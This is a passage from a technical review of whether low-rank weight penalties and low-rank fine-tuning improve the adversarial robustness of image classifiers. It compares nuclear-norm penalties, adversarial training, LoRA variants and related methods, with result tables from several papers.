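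Lower rank might even have increased the count if the weights had stayed the same size. The same team argued in a 2021 paper that when labels have aligned weight vectors, one perturbation can flip several of them at once.

In the deep networks, the penalty applied only to the final layer, whose rank cannot exceed the number of labels (20 for VOC2012 and 17 for Planet). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about lowering the rank throughout a deep network. The linear classifiers are a more direct test, but they also lost the most clean accuracy at moderate penalties.

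The weak effect of adversarial training is unusual. In other work it has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from near zero to about half, and with a large enough budget it should clearly affect a linear classifier too. The paper doesn't state the budget used in training, which may have been too small. The comparison was also uneven, because the penalty varied a thousandfold while adversarial training was either on or off.

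### What a controlled repeat would need

A repeat of the experiment could separate these explanations with a few changes:

- **Weight size.** One group of classifiers would have ordinary weight decay, tuned to give the same Frobenius norms as the nuclear-norm penalty. Another would have the penalty, with the weights rescaled to a fixed Frobenius norm after each update.
- **Clean accuracy.** The comparison would use classifiers with similar micro and macro F1 scores, and would count flips from "yes" to "no" separately from flips the other way.
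- **Training budget.** Adversarial training would use several budgets. The combination would then have to beat adversarial training alone at its best budget for the same clean accuracy.
- **Layers.** The penalty would apply to the hidden layers of the deep networks as well as the final one.
- **Generalisation gap.** The experimenters would report the attacked loss on both training and test data. The 2020 bound predicts that lower rank narrows the gap between them, and the count of flipped labels on test data cannot show this.

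The attacks would also need to include one that uses no gradients, in case the penalty or the training masks them.

### Do both defences favour the same singular values?

Among weight matrices with the same Frobenius norm, the one that a nuclear-norm penalty penalises least can be the one that a spectral-norm penalty penalises most. The table shows the two singular values of three matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 2.

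| Singular values | Nuclear norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.8, 0.87 | 2.67 | 1.8 |
| 1.41, 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

With only two singular values and a fixed Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is smallest when one value is zero, and the spectral norm is smallest when the two are equal. Any change that lowers one norm therefore raises the other. With three or more singular values, some changes lower both. For example, replacing (1.63, 0.82, 0.82) with (1.41, 1.41, 0) keeps the Frobenius norm at 2 but lowers the nuclear norm from 3.27 to 2.83 and the spectral norm from 1.63 to 1.41.

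Adversarial training acts more like a penalty on the spectral norm. Under the conditions of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's theorem, one form of adversarial training penalises the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training input. For a linear layer and an l2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the output by 0.2 if the layer's singular values are (2, 0), but by only 0.14 if they are (1.41, 1.41).

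The two defences no longer conflict if the weights are free to shrink, because both can then reduce the largest singular value. But in that case the low-rank penalty may add little beyond what weight decay or a larger training budget would achieve. Lowering the rank could also remove a weakness if the labels depend on only one direction of the input, because a layer then does not need a second large singular value.

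Other experiments that combined the two defences give little evidence of a joint benefit. Goldblum and colleagues found that lowering the rank of adversarially trained networks slightly reduced their robust accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues found that adversarial training helped networks of every rank but did not remove the disadvantage of low rank. Schotthöfer and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, and their low-rank network nearly matched the full network only when they added a penalty that made its singular values more equal. They also tested the networks with FGSM, which is a weak attack.

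According to *SORA*, nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT) penalises the nuclear norm of the changes an attack causes in the scores, which form a matrix with one row per image. The weight matrices can still have any rank, so NuAT is not a combination of this kind. The penalty is hard to tune. A coefficient of 4 works on CIFAR-10, but *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that the same coefficient reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.2%, compared with 27.2% at 1.25.

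### Low-rank updates are not low-rank weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large network. The trainer freezes each weight matrix W and learns an update with two thin factors, so the layer uses

W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The update has rank at most r, but the sum usually keeps the full rank of W.

A low-rank update can also raise or lower the spectral norm. For the earlier matrix with 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on its diagonal, subtracting 1 from the first entry is a rank-1 update that lowers the spectral norm from 2 to 1 and leaves the rank at 4. Adding 1 to that entry instead is also a rank-1 update, but it raises the spectral norm to 3.

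The generalisation argument for low rank partly carries over. If W is fixed before fine-tuning begins, only the update can fit chance patterns in the new training data. For a 768 by 768 matrix, an update of rank 32 has 48,128 free parameters instead of 589,824. Weight decay on the factors restricts the update further, because it acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) notes for attention layers.

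### Adversarial fine-tuning with low-rank updates

In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a vision transformer pretrained on clean ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on PGD examples. Their method adds low-rank updates to more parts of the network than LoRA usually does, and normalises the input to each update. They added the normalisation because adversarially and normally trained transformers differed most in their normalisation layers. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

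| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 | 82.8 | 48.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7 | 84.1 | 45.1 |
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.3 | 84.5 | 45.1 |
| FullLoRA, rank 16 | 2.5 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.9 | 87.1 | 46.9 |
| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.6 | 86.8 | 47.1 |

Robust accuracy rose with the rank of the update, as it did for the adversarially trained language-model adapter described earlier. Any benefit from having fewer free parameters was therefore smaller than the harm from restricting the update. At rank 32, FullLoRA took 8.4 hours instead of 11.2 and came within 1.4 points of full fine-tuning. The gap between ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning was larger on CIFAR-100, where LoRA reached 22.5% robust accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 27.5%. Some of the difference may be a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy,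 since the low-rank methods often had higher clean accuracy.

The gap could come from the low rank of the update or simply from training fewer parameters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) offers a useful comparison. Its method runs one epoch of adversarial training, finds the 5% of weights with the largest average gradients, and then fine-tunes only those. Such an update can have full rank even if it changes very few weights. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 768 by 768 matrix alters 0.13% of its entries but can give an update of rank 768.

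The sparse method trained 3.1 million parameters on the same kind of transformer and beat rank-32 LoRA, which trained 4.7 million, by 2.8 points under 20-step PGD. It led by about 3.4 points under AutoAttack on two other transformers. Having fewer parameters therefore doesn't explain LoRA's weaker results, and the restriction to low rank is a more likely cause. The sparse method also beat full fine-tuning on the first transformer, but that baseline may have been weak. In a related test, Wang and colleagues report 43.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD for an adversarially fine-tuned network of this type, while Yuan and colleagues report 52.9% with full fine-tuning.

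Low-rank updates can still add a lot of robustness to a model that had almost none. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a few labelled images per class. With 16 ImageNet images per class, adversarial training of the low-rank factors raised PGD accuracy from 5.5% to 57.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%. With one image per class, it raised PGD accuracy from 4.7% to 22.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.2% to 42.9%.

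The 57.6% figure needs checking with a stronger attack, because accuracy under FGSM was lower, at 54.7%. If both attacks used the same perturbation budget, this difference is a warning sign of gradient masking. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which is generally untrue of deep networks.

*AutoLoRa* (2023), by contrast, trains a low-rank branch on the clean loss and the full network on the adversarial loss, because the gradients of the two losses pointed in different directions and made training unstable. The low-rank branch keeps the clean objective from interfering with adversarial training, while the full-rank weights learn the robust features.

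### Low-rank structure in the attacks

Attacks may have low-rank structure, which could reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a combination of the rows of the Jacobian, which has one row per class. With ten classes, each gradient therefore lies in a subspace of at most ten dimensions, however many pixels the image has.

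A whole attack need not stay in one such subspace, because the Jacobian can change at every step and l-infinity attacks use the sign of the gradient, which can point outside the subspace. The result also gives little reason to lower the rank of the weights. A ten-class network with a hidden layer of rank 50 can still have a Jacobian of rank 10, and an attacker needs only one direction that changes the label.

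Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could save memory by storing each perturbation as a product of two thin matrices. But this requires the perturbation to have low rank when arranged as an image, which the argument about gradients does not establish. For example, a perturbation that brightens only the diagonal pixels of a 32 by 32 image lies along a single direction in input space, but it has rank 32 as a matrix.

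Their measurements support the idea better than the theory does. When they kept only the top 20% of each perturbation's singular values, the median l2 length needed for a successful attack rose slightly, from 2.27 to 2.44. For a 224 by 224 image, storing the perturbation as two low-rank factors would take about 40% of the memory of the full perturbation. They did not test this in adversarial training, where the network's stored activations usually take far more memory than the perturbations.

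In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) replace the attack in adversarial training with a penalty. For a given input, they write each ReLU layer as a subtraction along one direction. For example, the ReLU turns (3, −4, −3) into (3, 0, 0), which removes the part of the vector along (0, 0.8, 0.6). A network with L weight layers then splits into a part with no ReLUs and a correction of rank at most L − 1. The penalty discourages corrections large enough to change the predicted label. The method leaves the rank of the weight matrices unchanged, so the results are not evidence for low-rank regularisation.

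The table gives accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack. The budgets are fractions of each image's l2 length.

| Budget | Ordinary training (%) | Low-rank penalty (%) | 3-step PGD training (%) | 40-step PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 0.02 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.10 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| 0.15 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

The penalty matched PGD training only at budgets where the undefended network was also accurate. An epoch with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD training. But three-step PGD training takes about 13.4 seconds and was more robust than the penalty at the larger budgets.

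Johnson and Rim attribute the shortfall to attacks that leave the linear patch around the input. However, their formula can also be wrong inside the patch, because the direction it subtracts depends on the input. For example, if the input changes from (3, −4, −3) to (3, −3, −3), the ReLU's output stays at (3, 0, 0), but the formula gives (3, 0.36, −0.48) if it still subtracts the old direction. The directions are still informative, since removing the seven directions that the method identified from AutoAttack's perturbations reduced the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.
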